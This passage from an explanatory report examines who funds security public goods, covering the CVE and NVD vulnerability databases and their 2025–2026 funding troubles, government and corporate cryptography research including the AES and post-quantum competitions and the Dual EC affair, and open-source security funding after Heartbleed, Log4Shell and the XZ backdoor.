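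Developers also have little reason to buy that much cover. A company can't lose more than it owns, so damage beyond that point falls on victims and taxpayers whether or not the company was careful. Trout argues that the government would end up paying for much of the damage from a catastrophe anyway. He proposes that the government promise in advance to cover losses above a set level and demand something from developers in return, as it did when it charged nuclear operators a fee for similar protection.

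## Who pays for vulnerability databases

The scans that card companies require and insurers carry out look for known vulnerabilities, flaws in software or hardware that an attacker can exploit. The scanning companies don't have to discover these flaws themselves, because they can use two public lists that the US government pays for. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives each publicly known vulnerability a shared identifier. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds severity scores and lists of affected products.

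### From a flaw to an alert

Suppose a researcher finds that a company's file-sharing program lets strangers read other people's files, and reports this to the company. Many software makers are CVE Numbering Authorities, which may assign identifiers to flaws in their own products. If the company is one, its staff reproduce the problem, reserve an identifier such as CVE-2024-43573 (which belongs to a Windows flaw that Microsoft fixed in 2024), and write a short public record of the flaw. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, runs the CVE list under a contract with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It can also assign identifiers for products that no other authority covers.

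The NVD copies the new record within about an hour (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). Analysts at NIST, the US standards agency, may then "enrich" the record by adding a severity score, the type of coding error and standardised product names. A commercial scanner compares those names and version numbers with the software on a customer's network. If it finds the faulty version, it alerts the customer, who still has to install the update.

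| Step | Who does the work | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | A researcher | The researcher, an employer, or a software maker that offers rewards |
| Confirming it and writing the record | Usually the software maker | The software maker |
| Running the shared list | MITRE | The US government, through CISA |
| Adding scores and product names | NIST | The US government |
| Checking a customer's network | A scanning company | The customer |
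| Installing the update | The customer's staff | The customer |

Somebody also has to write the update, and for free software that is often an unpaid volunteer.

Customers pay for the steps that nobody will do for free. Anyone can read the CVE list, but a scanning company can limit its alerts to subscribers. Software makers are a partial exception, because the records they write also help people who never buy from them. But they have to warn their own customers about flaws anyway, and writing the record lets them choose the wording.

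CVE records are often poor. *CVE at a Crossroads* (Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, 2025) explains that CVE accepts records that don't properly identify the affected product or its versions. NIST's additions stay in the NVD and never reach the original CVE list. A volunteer maintains the web form that numbering authorities use most often to submit records.

### Why the identifier has to be free

Before CVE, each security company had its own names for flaws. One flaw discovered in 1991 let intruders reach shared files by guessing a code. A commercial database called it "nfs-guess", a commercial scanner called it "NFS file handle guessing check", and CERT described it, along with several other flaws, in a warning with a different title. To tell whether these were the same flaw, people had to compare the descriptions. David Mann and Steven Christey of MITRE used this example in 1999 when they proposed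 a common list.

A shared identifier saves more work as the number of catalogues grows. Translating directly between 20 catalogues takes 190 comparisons, one for each pair, while matching each catalogue to a common list takes only 20.

An identifier is useful because other people use it too. The 2025 attacks on Microsoft's SharePoint software involved four different flaws. Chris Butera of CISA told The Record (2025) that the identifiers let everyone know they were talking about the same ones. An administrator could take a number from a government warning, look it up in a scanner and find the right update on Microsoft's website.

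If MITRE charged $5,000 a year for access to the CVE list, a large bank would pay, but many small hospitals and volunteer programmers would not. Warnings that used CVE numbers would be much less useful to them, so they would switch to a free naming system. The bank would then have to translate between the two systems, and would be paying for a worse service than it used to get free. Excluding those who didn't pay would also save MITRE almost nothing, because letting one more hospital read the list costs very little.

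### The contract that nearly ran out

The US government has been CVE's only funder since 1999. Some members of Congress saw the danger in this years before it caused a crisis. Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the Department of Homeland Security to replace its "piecemeal, short-term" contracts with a dedicated line in its budget, according to Defense Daily's *House Commerce Committee Republicans Urge DHS, MITRE To Improve Management*.

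On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned the CVE board, the outside experts and officials who advise the programme, that its contract to run CVE would expire the next day. MITRE told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that the website would stay up but would add no new vulnerabilities. That night CISA used an option in the contract to extend it by 11 months, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse*.

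CISA later denied that money had been the problem. *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program* called it "a contract administration issue" that the agency resolved before the contract lapsed. That doesn't quite fit with MITRE's statement, which said CISA had "identified incremental funding". But the difference is small for anyone relying on the list, because a late signature would have stopped new records just as a lack of money would.

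Hours before CISA announced the extension, some board members launched the CVE Foundation, a non-profit they had already been planning. They hoped it would take over the programme and end its dependence on one government. Tom Alrich, who writes about software security, said in Energy Central's *The good news is CISA will probably keep paying* that he believed organisations and governments had promised the foundation more than enough money to run CVE. He gave no names or amounts, so this is weak evidence that other funders were ready.

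The foundation's ability to raise money was never tested. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (March 2026) reported that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract and removed the deadline. According to its sources, CVE now seemed to have a protected line in CISA's budget. Pete Allor, a board member and co-founder of the foundation, said CVE had previously competed with other projects for leftover money. He also suggested that the foundation might no longer need to replace the existing arrangement.

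The new contract's value is secret, even from the board. MITRE has refused a board member's repeated requests to see the contract. The best public figure is an award of about $40 million in 2024, which KrebsOnSecurity found on the government's spending website, USAspending.gov. CVE's share may have been smaller, because MITRE's warning letter said the expiring arrangement also covered several related programmes. Even the full $40 million would be about $1 for every $4,800 that customers spent on security that year.

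### The attempt to write CVE into law

A budget line is safer than leftover money, but a later administration can remove it. In June 2026 two members of Congress, Delia Ramirez and George Whitesides, proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would have given CVE a basis in law and defined CISA's role. It would also have created a 15-member board to set policy, with seats for industry, researchers and foreign governments.

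Tod Beardsley, a CVE board member, reviewed the text in an article for runZero (2026), the security company where he works. Under it, any money that Congress gave CVE would have remained available until CISA spent it, instead of expiring at the end of the year. CISA could also have accepted voluntary contributions from abroad. Beardsley liked much of this, but worried that explicit American control might encourage other countries to start their own numbering systems. He also pointed out that other countries work happily with NASA, even though it is clearly an American agency.

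The amendment never reached a vote in the House because the Rules Committee did not select it for debate, according to Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026). The Senate's bill did not mention CVE as of July, when Beardsley wrote. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) noted that the two chambers were still reconciling their bills in early October. Neither chamber had adopted the proposal, though negotiators could still have added it.

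Lindsey Cerkovnik, whose office at CISA helps oversee CVE, said that the legal recognition offered by the amendment would help, but that its detailed rules could make the programme slow to adapt. Her main example of why it may need to adapt was AI companies, which may need a larger role as their models find more flaws.

### More flaws than NIST can describe

The NVD has fared worse than CVE. A contract for the staff who enrich its records lapsed in early 2024, and a backlog built up. NIST later found money to resume the work but never cleared the backlog.

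NIST (2026) blames this partly on growth in submissions, which rose by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025. Its analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, but still could not clear the backlog. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were almost a third higher than in the same period of 2025.

On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every record in the NVD. It now prioritizes selected categories, such as flaws in critical software, and still puts flaws that attackers are known to be using near the front of the queue. NIST still lists the rest in the NVD but labels them as not scheduled for immediate work. It gave the same status to the whole backlog from before March 2026. It also stopped routinely calculating its own severity score when the numbering authority had already supplied one. Users can email NIST to ask it to work on a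 particular record.

The number of new CVE records has kept rising. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that CVE had published more than 67,000 new records in 2026 by mid-September. *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) gives a forecast of 96,000 for the whole year. If NIST only matched its 2025 output, its highest yet, it would enrich about 44 percent as many records as CVE was adding.

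AI is one reason for the increase, because models can now search code for flaws much faster than people can. There are probably other reasons, since submissions were rising quickly before AI tools could find many flaws. Neither Starks nor O'Flaherty says what share of the new records AI accounts for.

CVE has announced a pilot in which selected AI companies assign identifiers to flaws that their own models discover. This moves some of the paperwork to the companies that create it, but it does not pay for NIST's analysts or for the engineers who have to decide which of the new flaws are urgent.

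In August 2026 NIST asked the public 30 questions about how to modernise the NVD, including the use of automation and AI. Leiserson and his co-authors had already proposed a simpler change, in which CVE would reject records until the numbering authority filled in the missing details. Software makers know their own products' names and versions better than government analysts do, and because several hundred numbering authorities would share the work, the system could grow with the number of flaws.

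The proposal by Leiserson and colleagues seems sound for product names and versions, where makers have little to gain by lying, but less so for severity scores, because a maker might play down its own flaws. They argue that customers and researchers would notice a pattern in public records, and that there is little evidence that NIST's additions are more accurate. But they concede that some laws and contracts give makers a reason to understate a flaw, because a serious one brings extra duties.

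CISA published its own plan for better records in September 2026. Alrich told Starks that the plan would do nothing about the biggest problem, the large and growing share of new records that lack a machine-readable product identifier. Without that identifier, a scanner can't automatically match the flaw to a customer's software.

### Private and foreign alternatives

Security companies had their own vulnerability databases before CVE existed, and many still do. They can charge for details that CVE lacks, such as whether criminals are using a flaw or how urgently a particular customer needs to fix it. NIST's decision to add details to fewer CVE records should bring them more business, at least from customers who can afford their services.

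But these companies still use CVE numbers. Tenable, which sells one of the best-known scanners, called the CVE programme an important pillar of cybersecurity in *MITRE CVE Program Funding Extended For One Year* (2025). Although VulnCheck sells its own vulnerability database, it reserved blocks of CVE identifiers during the funding scare so that numbering could continue if the programme faltered.

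Volunteers ran the Open Sourced Vulnerability Database (OSVDB) as a free alternative. They shut it down in April 2016, saying that the industry had not wanted to contribute to or support it. Risk Based Security, a company with close ties to the project, continued to sell a commercial database called VulnDB. So companies would buy detailed vulnerability information, but too few would help pay for a version that their competitors could also use.

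Governments have built most of the other alternatives. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs a database that adds its own information to CVE identifiers, and Japan and South Korea have national programmes that also refer to those identifiers. ENISA has also taken on more of CVE's own work, becoming a numbering authority in 2024 and overseeing other European numbering authorities since November 2025. It now wants the same rank in the programme as CISA and MITRE.

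In April 2025, Luxembourg's computer emergency centre launched GCVE, a system in which independent organisations can issue their own identifiers without permission from a central body. GCVE can include existing CVE numbers, and it would survive the loss of any one contract. However, two organisations could give the same flaw different numbers, which is the problem CVE was meant to solve. Casey Ellis, the founder of the security company Bugcrowd, made the same criticism of split standards to SC Media.

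Some in Europe remain uneasy about relying on an American contract. CSO Online reported early discussions about amending the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on product security, to refer to an identifier managed by ENISA instead of CVE. If that happened, software makers selling in both markets might have to track two numbers for each flaw.

### Whether industry could pay

The security industry could easily afford CVE. If the more than 530 numbering authorities split $40 million a year equally, each would pay about $75,000. Some are research groups or government agencies that couldn't or wouldn't pay, but a few dozen large software and security companies could cover all of it. Many already pay staff to write CVE records.

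Having many funders would also make the programme harder to stop. Brian Behlendorf, a veteran open-source developer, called for a "Redundant Array of Independent Donors" in an email that Coopersmith (2025) quoted. The name is a pun on RAID, which stores data on several disks so that it survives if one fails. Companies that paid might also get faster improvements. Alrich argues that MITRE does only what its contract requires, so users who complain to it about bad records have the wrong organisation. They would have more influence if they paid for the contract.

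It is hard to get companies to fund CVE voluntarily, because a scanning company that gave $5 million would receive the same list as a competitor that gave nothing. A donor to a public database of AI incidents would face the same problem. Leiserson and colleagues add that offering donors something extra could be even worse. For a software maker, the most valuable favour would be influence over how the list describes flaws in its own products. CISA also argues that the list should stay free and under vendor-neutral management, though CISA has an interest in keeping control.

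Companies that only use the list have less reason to distort it, because they want it to be accurate. Leiserson and colleagues think that some would contribute, but that CVE could not count on them every year. They therefore want several governments and philanthropies to provide most of the money, with limits on how much can come from industry at any one time.

One reader of KrebsOnSecurity suggested charging software makers for each CVE record instead. The makers of the most flawed products would pay the most, which seems fair, but the fee would also reward makers for fixing flaws without disclosing them, much as heavy fines for data breaches can discourage firms from looking for breaches. Free-software projects often have no income to pay such a fee. A compulsory charge on large security companies would avoid both problems, but a government would have to impose it.

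It is hard to know whether companies would pay if the US government stopped, because it never has. Companies didn't fund CVE for 26 years, but that is weak evidence that they wouldn't, since they had little reason to pay for something the government already provided. OSVDB is a closer test, and it failed, but it was competing with a free government list. The fairest test would have been for the CVE Foundation to take over in March 2026 and ask companies for the money.

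## Who pays for cryptography research

Cryptography is the mathematics of keeping messages secret and proving who sent them. A flaw in a cryptographic method could affect every product that uses it, whereas a record in a vulnerability database usually describes a flaw in one product. Researchers invent these methods and try to break them, standards bodies choose which ones to recommend for general use, and companies build them into products. Customers pay for the products, but governments and universities have paid for much of the research and standards work behind them.

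### Grants for public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key, perhaps by courier. If every pair of users on a network needs its own key, 1,000 users need 499,500 keys. In *New Directions in Cryptography*, Diffie and Hellman (1976) proposed giving each user a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to that user, and a private key, which only that user has and which decrypts them. A year later, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found a practical system of this kind, RSA, whose security depends on how hard it is to split a large number into its prime factors.

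The National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government agency that funds basic research, partly supported Diffie and Hellman's work at Stanford, according to the first page of their paper. Merkle (1979), a Stanford student who had helped develop the idea, acknowledged the same NSF grant in his thesis and also thanked the research offices of the Air Force and the Army. The NSF and the Office of Naval Research supported the work at MIT. These acknowledgements give no amounts.

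Public money alone was not enough. Clifford Cocks of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had found something close to RSA several years earlier, but GCHQ kept it secret until the late 1990s. In ACM's *Oral History of Ron Rivest*, Rivest says that as far as he knows the agency never used it. In *The Early Days of RSA*, he lists "Do cryptography in public" as one of the lessons.

### The company founded on the RSA patent

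MIT's government research contract required it to seek a patent on RSA, according to a book by Simson Garfinkel that the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein quotes. MIT received the patent in 1983 and licensed it exclusively to the inventors' new company, RSA Data Security (Bidzos 2022, *Inside the Encryption Wars*).

The company had a monopoly in the United States but hardly any customers. It first tried to make a chip for secure telephones, but that failed. A car parts maker was interested in using RSA in door locks, but only at less than 10 cents each. The company almost went bankrupt in 1986. Jim Bidzos took over that year and concentrated on licensing software. Rivest says there was no real market until the web arrived in the 1990s.

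In 1995, 18 years after the invention, RSA Data Security had revenue of only about $11.6 million and a profit of $950,000, according to its 1996 announcement, *Security Dynamics to Acquire RSA in Transaction Valued at Approximately $200 Million*. The buyer, Security Dynamics, sold devices that display log-in codes and later renamed itself RSA Security.

Some of the proceeds went back to research. MIT owned shares in the company and used them to endow a professorship, and Bidzos says that by 1997 the patent had earned MIT more than any other in its history. The company also opened a research group, RSA Laboratories, in 1992.

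RSA Laboratories' budget is not public, but it was probably small. RSA Security's *Form 10-K* (2005) shows that the company spent $61.9 million on research and development in 2004, a fifth of its $307.5 million revenue, but that spending includes the engineering and testing of ordinary products. In a 2005 Associated Press story, Bergstein counted eight people in RSA Laboratories, out of about 1,200 employees at the company. If each cost $250,000 a year, the group's budget would have been about $2 million, or less than 1 percent of revenue.

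### How NIST runs a competition

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) with influence from the NSA, and the US government adopted it in 1977. Its keys were so short that by the 1990s a determined attacker could try them all. In 1997, NIST began looking for a replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES).

*Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2000) describes how NIST invited designs from anyone, accepted 15 and asked the world's cryptographers to attack them. Researchers presented their results at public conferences and sent in written comments. NIST used these to choose five finalists in 1999, then invited another round of attacks. The NSA tested how the finalists would run in hardware. According to NIST's slides on the final choice, there was no known attack on any of the five, so speed, efficiency and flexibility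 helped decide it. NIST chose Rijndael, designed by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen.

The designers came from both companies and universities. IBM and RSA Laboratories each had a finalist. Daemen worked for a smart card company and Rijmen for the university KU Leuven. Ross Anderson and two other academics designed another finalist, Serpent. NIST offered no prize money, and entrants had to agree to let anyone use their design royalty-free if it won.

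Competitors had a good reason to attack each other's designs. At the first conference in 1998, six researchers, including designers of Serpent and of Twofish, another finalist, broke Deutsche Telekom's entry, MAGENTA. The critics' employers paid for this expert criticism, so NIST did not have to.

NIST used the same approach for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. A large quantum computer could factor numbers quickly enough to break RSA. Nobody has built one that large, but a spy could store encrypted messages now and decrypt them if someone does.

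| | AES | Post-quantum cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| Formal call | September 1997 | December 2016 |
| Entries accepted | 15 | 69, out of 82 submitted |
| Later rounds | 5 finalists in 1999 | 26 entries in 2019, then 7 finalists and 8 alternates in 2020 |
| Selection | Rijndael, October 2000 | Four methods in July 2022, a fifth in March 2025 |
| First standards | December 2001 | August 2024 |

Researchers broke several of the post-quantum entries within weeks. Early in 2022, Ward Beullens of IBM's Zurich laboratory broke the signature scheme Rainbow, a finalist, recovering a key at its lowest security level in a weekend on a laptop. His IBM colleagues had helped design three of the four methods that NIST selected that July. The team behind Kyber, the winning method for exchanging keys, also included employees of the chip companies Arm and NXP and academics from several countries.

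### Why it is hard to sell a failed attack

Nobody can prove outright that a practical cipher is secure, so users trust one mainly because capable people have tried to break it and failed. Suppose a new cipher has a 20 percent chance of containing a serious weakness, and a good team would find such a weakness half the time. The chance of a weakness falls to about 11 percent after one team tries and fails, and to less than 1 percent after five do.

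Everyone who uses the method benefits from those failures, whether or not they paid for them. As with tiger teams, a buyer also can't easily tell how good the attackers were. So a failed attack does badly on two of the purchase tests, keeping the benefit and judging quality. (A failed search for dangerous behaviour in an AI model is hard to sell for similar reasons.)

A successful attack is much easier to sell. People used to contact RSA Data Security claiming to have broken its algorithm and offering to explain how for a price, according to a podcast summary from RSAC, which runs the RSA Conference. The company responded with the RSA Factoring Challenge, which offered prizes for factoring numbers on a published list.

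This is a clever way to buy evidence, because everyone can see from an unclaimed prize that the problem is still hard, and the company pays only if somebody solves it. But people who try and fail get no prize money. A university can pay them a salary while they work on the problem, and they can publish what they learn.

Failed attacks can also give false confidence if everyone tries similar ones. SIKE, another post-quantum entry, used a method that had survived 11 years of public study. In July 2022, weeks after NIST had kept SIKE for further study, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven broke it in about an hour on a single processor core, using a 1997 theorem that few cryptographers knew. Microsoft, whose researchers had helped design SIKE, paid them a $50,000 prize, much less than it would have cost to replace SIKE if the world had adopted it.

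### What customers do buy

The new standards are free to read and use, but replacing old encryption is expensive. An organisation has to find every program and device that uses it, check which ones can run the new methods, and test or replace the rest. In 2024 the White House estimated that this would cost US civilian agencies about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. Much of that would pay for staff and contractors.

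Equipment makers should gain too. The firewall replacements behind Gartner's higher growth forecast for 2027 would add about $1.1 billion in sales that year. A customer who buys a firewall gets a machine that its competitors can't use.

RSA Security's accounts show how hard it is to charge for mathematics that competitors can use. The RSA patent expired in 2000, and by early 2005 the company was telling investors that free products were putting pressure on sales of its encryption toolkit, BSAFE. OpenSSL was the best-known free alternative. The company had also sold more than 19 million log-in devices, which were still bringing in substantial revenue.

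### The cost of relying on governments

The agencies that protect a government's secrets also try to read the secrets of others. In 1977 MIT's lawyers held up copies of the RSA paper while they checked whether mailing them would break arms export rules. Around the same time George Davida, an academic who had applied for a patent on an encryption device, received an order not to disclose his invention to anyone but federal agents, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982).

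The NSA later did more serious damage to a standard. *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (Bernstein and Lange, 2016) cites news reports from September 2013 about a $250 million-a-year NSA programme. Its aims included inserting vulnerabilities into systems and influencing standards for commercial public-key technology. The reports pointed to Dual EC, a random number generator that NIST standardised in 2006. Programs use these generators to make keys, so anyone who can predict the output may be able to work out the keys.

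Dual EC relies on two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve on which points can be added together. At each step the generator computes a secret number r. It outputs most of the digits of the point rQ and uses the point rP to set its next secret state. Anyone who chose the points so that P = eQ, and kept the number e, could reconstruct rQ from the output and multiply it by e. The result, e(rQ) = r(eQ) = rP, reveals the generator's next state and all its later output.

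Two Microsoft employees, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility publicly in 2007, but NIST did not withdraw Dual EC until 2014. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make Dual EC the default generator in BSAFE, more than a third of what the relevant division had earned in the previous year. RSA Security denied knowingly adopting a flawed generator. If the report is right, RSA Security was willing to sell the default at a time when competition from free software was hurting its business.

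This history also damaged trust in better work. In *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, Cook (2026) cites Dual EC as a good reason people were suspicious of the elliptic curves in NIST's 2000 standard for digital signatures. Each curve has an equation such as y² = x³ − 3x + b, and a starting value called a seed determines b. A scrambling step makes it impractical to choose b first and then find a seed that produces it. But the NSA supplied the seeds without explanation, and it could have tried huge numbers of them until it found a curve with a weakness that only it knew about.

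Valsorda offered a prize, with money from about a dozen people, for finding out where the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves came from (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026). People who looked into it thought that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had made them by scrambling a joke sentence about giving himself and a colleague a raise. In October 2026, three years after Valsorda's offer, Anthropic's researchers used their Claude model to find that the seeds came from timestamps (*Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, 2026). Someone had started an ordinary random number generator from a computer's clock and tried its outputs in turn until one gave a suitable curve. The seed for P-256, one of the standard's main curves, came from a run that started on 16 August 1997. Valsorda confirmed the result with his own program.

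The discovery rules out the most detailed version of the suspected trick, which required choosing among about 2⁷⁰ seeds. Even if the NSA could have picked any of the roughly 63 million (2²⁶) seconds in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable curves after it, it would have had only about 2³⁰ choices, a trillion times fewer than the trick needed. The standards contain only 10 of the 21 suitable seeds in Valsorda's reconstruction, and nobody knows why the others were left out.

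Anthropic points out that most researchers already trusted the curves, so the suspicion probably harmed public confidence more than anyone's security. A short note from the NSA in 2000 could have prevented most of that harm. Competitions with public attacks reduce this danger but don't remove a government's influence over who gets research money. The cryptographer Phillip Rogaway criticises the NSA's influence on academic cryptography in the Charles Babbage Institute's *Phillip Rogaway Oral History* (2024).

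### Companies that paid for research

But private companies have paid for some of the most important work. IBM developed the forerunner of DES partly because banks wanted to protect messages to and from cash machines. Diffie and Hellman also listed "remote cash dispensers" among the new uses for cryptography. Peter Shor was at AT&T's Bell Labs when he discovered in 1994 how a quantum computer could factor large numbers. Companies this large could use discoveries in many of their products, and a well-known laboratory helped them recruit.

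Paul Kocher's company, Cryptography Research, is a better example of research that paid for itself. Kocher and his colleagues showed that an attacker could discover a key by measuring how long a chip took to use it or how much power the chip drew. The company patented ways to prevent the power attack and licensed them to chip makers. Rambus paid about $340 million for the company in a 2011 merger, which Kocher discusses in an interview for the Charles Babbage Institute (2023). The attacks were public, but chip makers needed to protect their own products, and the patents let the company charge for the defence.

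Blockchain companies have paid for research on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. University researchers invented these proofs in the 1980s, and the proofs became commercially useful when cryptocurrency developers wanted to hide the details of payments or to check thousands of transactions with one short proof.

The currency Zcash, launched in 2016, had a new way of paying for cryptography research. For its first four years, 20 percent of newly created coins went to its founders, investors, employees, the company behind it and a non-profit foundation. In 2019 the company's cryptographers published Halo, a method that removed the need for a secret set-up step that could let someone forge proofs. Competitors could copy Halo, but the company and many of its staff held Zcash coins, which would be worth more if the method improved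 the currency. A coin can therefore help researchers profit from their work, somewhat as a patent does, but the research budget then depends on the coin's price.

These companies also bear much of the loss when the mathematics is wrong, and few ordinary businesses could lose as much from one mistake in a cryptography paper. In 2018 Ariel Gabizon, who worked for the Zcash company, found a flaw in the published method it relied on that could have let an attacker create unlimited counterfeit coins. The company fixed the flaw before telling the public.

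Their interest sometimes extends to older cryptography. *Supercharging the NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds Bounty* asked the Ethereum community to add to Valsorda's prize because a proposed Ethereum feature would use P-256. But even with the bonus for donating it to charity, the whole prize was only $36,864, and the NIST curves protect far more than Ethereum.

### Public funding in 2026

The White House asked Congress to cut the NSF's annual budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, but Congress approved $8.75 billion that January. These figures cover every field the NSF supports, so they don't show what happened to cryptography grants. Even a temporary cut could do lasting harm, because the post-quantum competition took almost eight years from the call for entries to the first standards, and many of the people who tried to break its entries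 were academics who depend on grants.

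## Who pays for the security of open-source software

Most companies rely on free encryption software rather than writing their own. One example is OpenSSL, a library of ready-made code that many websites use to set up secure connections. OpenSSL is open source, which means its developers publish the code and let anyone use, change and share it. Open-source programs also run in televisions, office printers and cars (Kamp, *Quality Software Costs Money*).

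A company that builds a product on free code saves the cost of writing it, but somebody still has to find and repair its flaws. As with any public good, each company has a reason to let others pay for that work. A company may not even realise the work needs funding, because users tend to assume that plenty of people check popular code.

In the late 1990s Simon Kelley, a British systems administrator, wrote a small networking program called Dnsmasq because he wanted to know when his modem had disconnected. By 2014 it was in hundreds of millions of phones and home routers. Portside's *How Heartbleed Broke the Internet* reports that Kelley had just left his day job, after Comcast, an internet provider that used his code, gave him a nine-month contract. He did not know who would pay him after that.

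### OpenSSL before Heartbleed

Late on New Year's Eve 2011, Stephen Henson, OpenSSL's only full-time developer, accepted a new feature that contained a serious mistake. The feature, called a heartbeat, lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the message back. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send a single letter, label it as 64,000 letters long, and get back whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. No one reported the flaw, now called Heartbleed, until April 2014.

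Eleven developers, nearly all of them volunteers, worked on OpenSSL's more than half a million lines of code. MIT Technology Review's *Where's the Next Heartbleed Bug Lurking?* (2014) reported that the project had received $2,000 in donations the year before. Kamp estimated that this would pay a good programmer for about 20 hours.

OpenSSL had paying customers, but they never brought in more than $1 million a year. They paid $250 an hour for work they needed themselves, such as adding a feature or making the library run on unusual equipment. American defence agencies paid for work on FIPS certification, which shows that encryption software meets a US government standard. Steve Marquess, who raised money for the project, thought the certification work did nothing for the overall quality of the code. Each contract specified what the developers had to deliver, which left no time for security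 reviews. Nobody was paying to check the shared code that everyone relied on, and the project had never had a security audit.

More money would not have solved everything. Marquess had about $100,000 of signed contracts that nobody was free to work on, because few people knew the code well enough and most of them had other jobs. Google and many other rich companies used OpenSSL, and their engineers missed the flaw for two years.

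### The money after Heartbleed

In the week after the news broke, about 200 people gave OpenSSL a total of around $9,000, mostly in gifts of $5 or $10. At the project's consulting rate, that would buy 36 hours of work. Marquess thought OpenSSL needed at least six full-time developers.

Large companies gave much more. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, started the Core Infrastructure Initiative within weeks. According to OpenForum Europe (2015), 19 companies pledged almost $4 million to it for critical projects. The initiative paid two people to work full time on OpenSSL for three years and paid for an audit.

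In 2023 OpenSSL said it had always expected this money to be a short-term measure. The companies had made fixed pledges during an emergency and had less reason to renew them once it was over. Sponsors still gave money, but the amount changed from year to year and was never enough to hire people. Contracts for specific features did not provide a steady income either.

OpenSSL succeeded by selling support. Since 2020 its main income has come from companies that want services the free download does not include: technical help, fixes for old versions that the project has otherwise stopped updating, or a copy of its FIPS certificate under their own name. By 2023 it had just over 70 of these contracts, which paid for eight people to work full time. The old consulting jobs had tied the developers to particular tasks, but support contracts also helped pay for general work on the library, which benefits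 users who pay nothing.

### OpenSSL's finances now

The OpenSSL project reorganised in 2024 into two bodies with different funding sources. The OpenSSL Corporation (2026) serves commercial users and got all its 2025 revenue from support contracts. That year it nearly doubled its staff to 21, came close to breaking even, and kept 86 percent of its customers. If each employee cost $150,000, its revenue would have been at least about $3 million.

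The OpenSSL Foundation, which serves non-commercial users, has less secure funding. In December 2024 it was paying for its expansion out of old reserves and expected to rely almost entirely on fundraising in future (OpenSSL Foundation, 2024). It offers companies named sponsorships, mostly for $5,000 to $100,000 a year.

OpenSSL's statistics for 2025 show how much each group contributes.

| Who did the work in 2025 | Share of code changes | Share of reviews |
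|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL Corporation | 31.7% | 32.7% |
| OpenSSL Foundation | 18.2% | 39.1% |
| Oracle | 12.2% | 14.4% |
| Other companies and institutions | 17.3% | 11.6% |
| Individuals | 20.6% | 2.2% |

Individuals still write a fifth of the changes but do hardly any of the reviewing, and it was reviewers who missed Heartbleed. The Foundation, which depends on donations, does the largest share of reviews. These counts don't reflect effort, so a glance at a spelling correction counts as much as a week spent on difficult code. OpenSSL is still in much better shape than it was in 2014, although Tomas Mraz alone did a quarter of all the reviews.

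### Log4Shell and the XZ backdoor

The next big alarm came in December 2021, over a flaw called Log4Shell in Log4j, a library that Java programs use to record events. If a recorded message contained a specially written address, Log4j could fetch code from that address and run it. An attacker could take over some servers just by typing the address into a chat window or a search box. Volunteers maintained the library, and the flaw affected a huge number of companies.

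The White House called technology companies to a meeting the following month. In May 2022 the Linux Foundation and its Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which was founded in 2020 and took over from the Core Infrastructure Initiative, presented a ten-point plan costing about $150 million over two years. Companies pledged about $30 million towards the plan. Microsoft and Google had also put $5 million into Alpha-Omega, a new fund for open-source security.

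Some of this funding lasted longer than the pledges made after Heartbleed. Alpha-Omega was still making grants four years later, and by March 2026 it had made more than 70, worth over $20 million, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). But the shared fund never came close to the $75 million a year that its organisers had proposed in the 2022 plan. In 2025 Alpha-Omega spent $5.8 million on 14 projects and OpenSSF's technical council awarded just over $660,000 (OpenSSF, 2026), a total of about $6.5 million, or less than a tenth of the proposed amount. These figures understate the total effort because they leave out engineers whom companies pay to work directly on open-source code.

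XZ Utils, a set of file-compression tools included in most versions of Linux, had a different weakness. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful changes. Other accounts, probably run by the same people, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share control, which he eventually did. In early 2024 Jia Tan released versions with a hidden backdoor that could have given its author access to a great many servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor that March while investigating why log-ins were taking half a second longer than usual. The compromised versions had not yet reached most Linux users.

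No industry pledge on the scale of those in 2014 or 2022 followed, perhaps because Freund had prevented most of the damage. But that November GitHub, the Microsoft company that hosts much of the world's open-source code, started a $1.25 million fund that offered projects about $10,000 each. A grant of that size would not have paid for a second XZ maintainer. The attackers offered Collin free labour, and an overworked, unpaid maintainer has little reason to refuse it and few ways to check who is offering it.

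### A government that pays for maintenance

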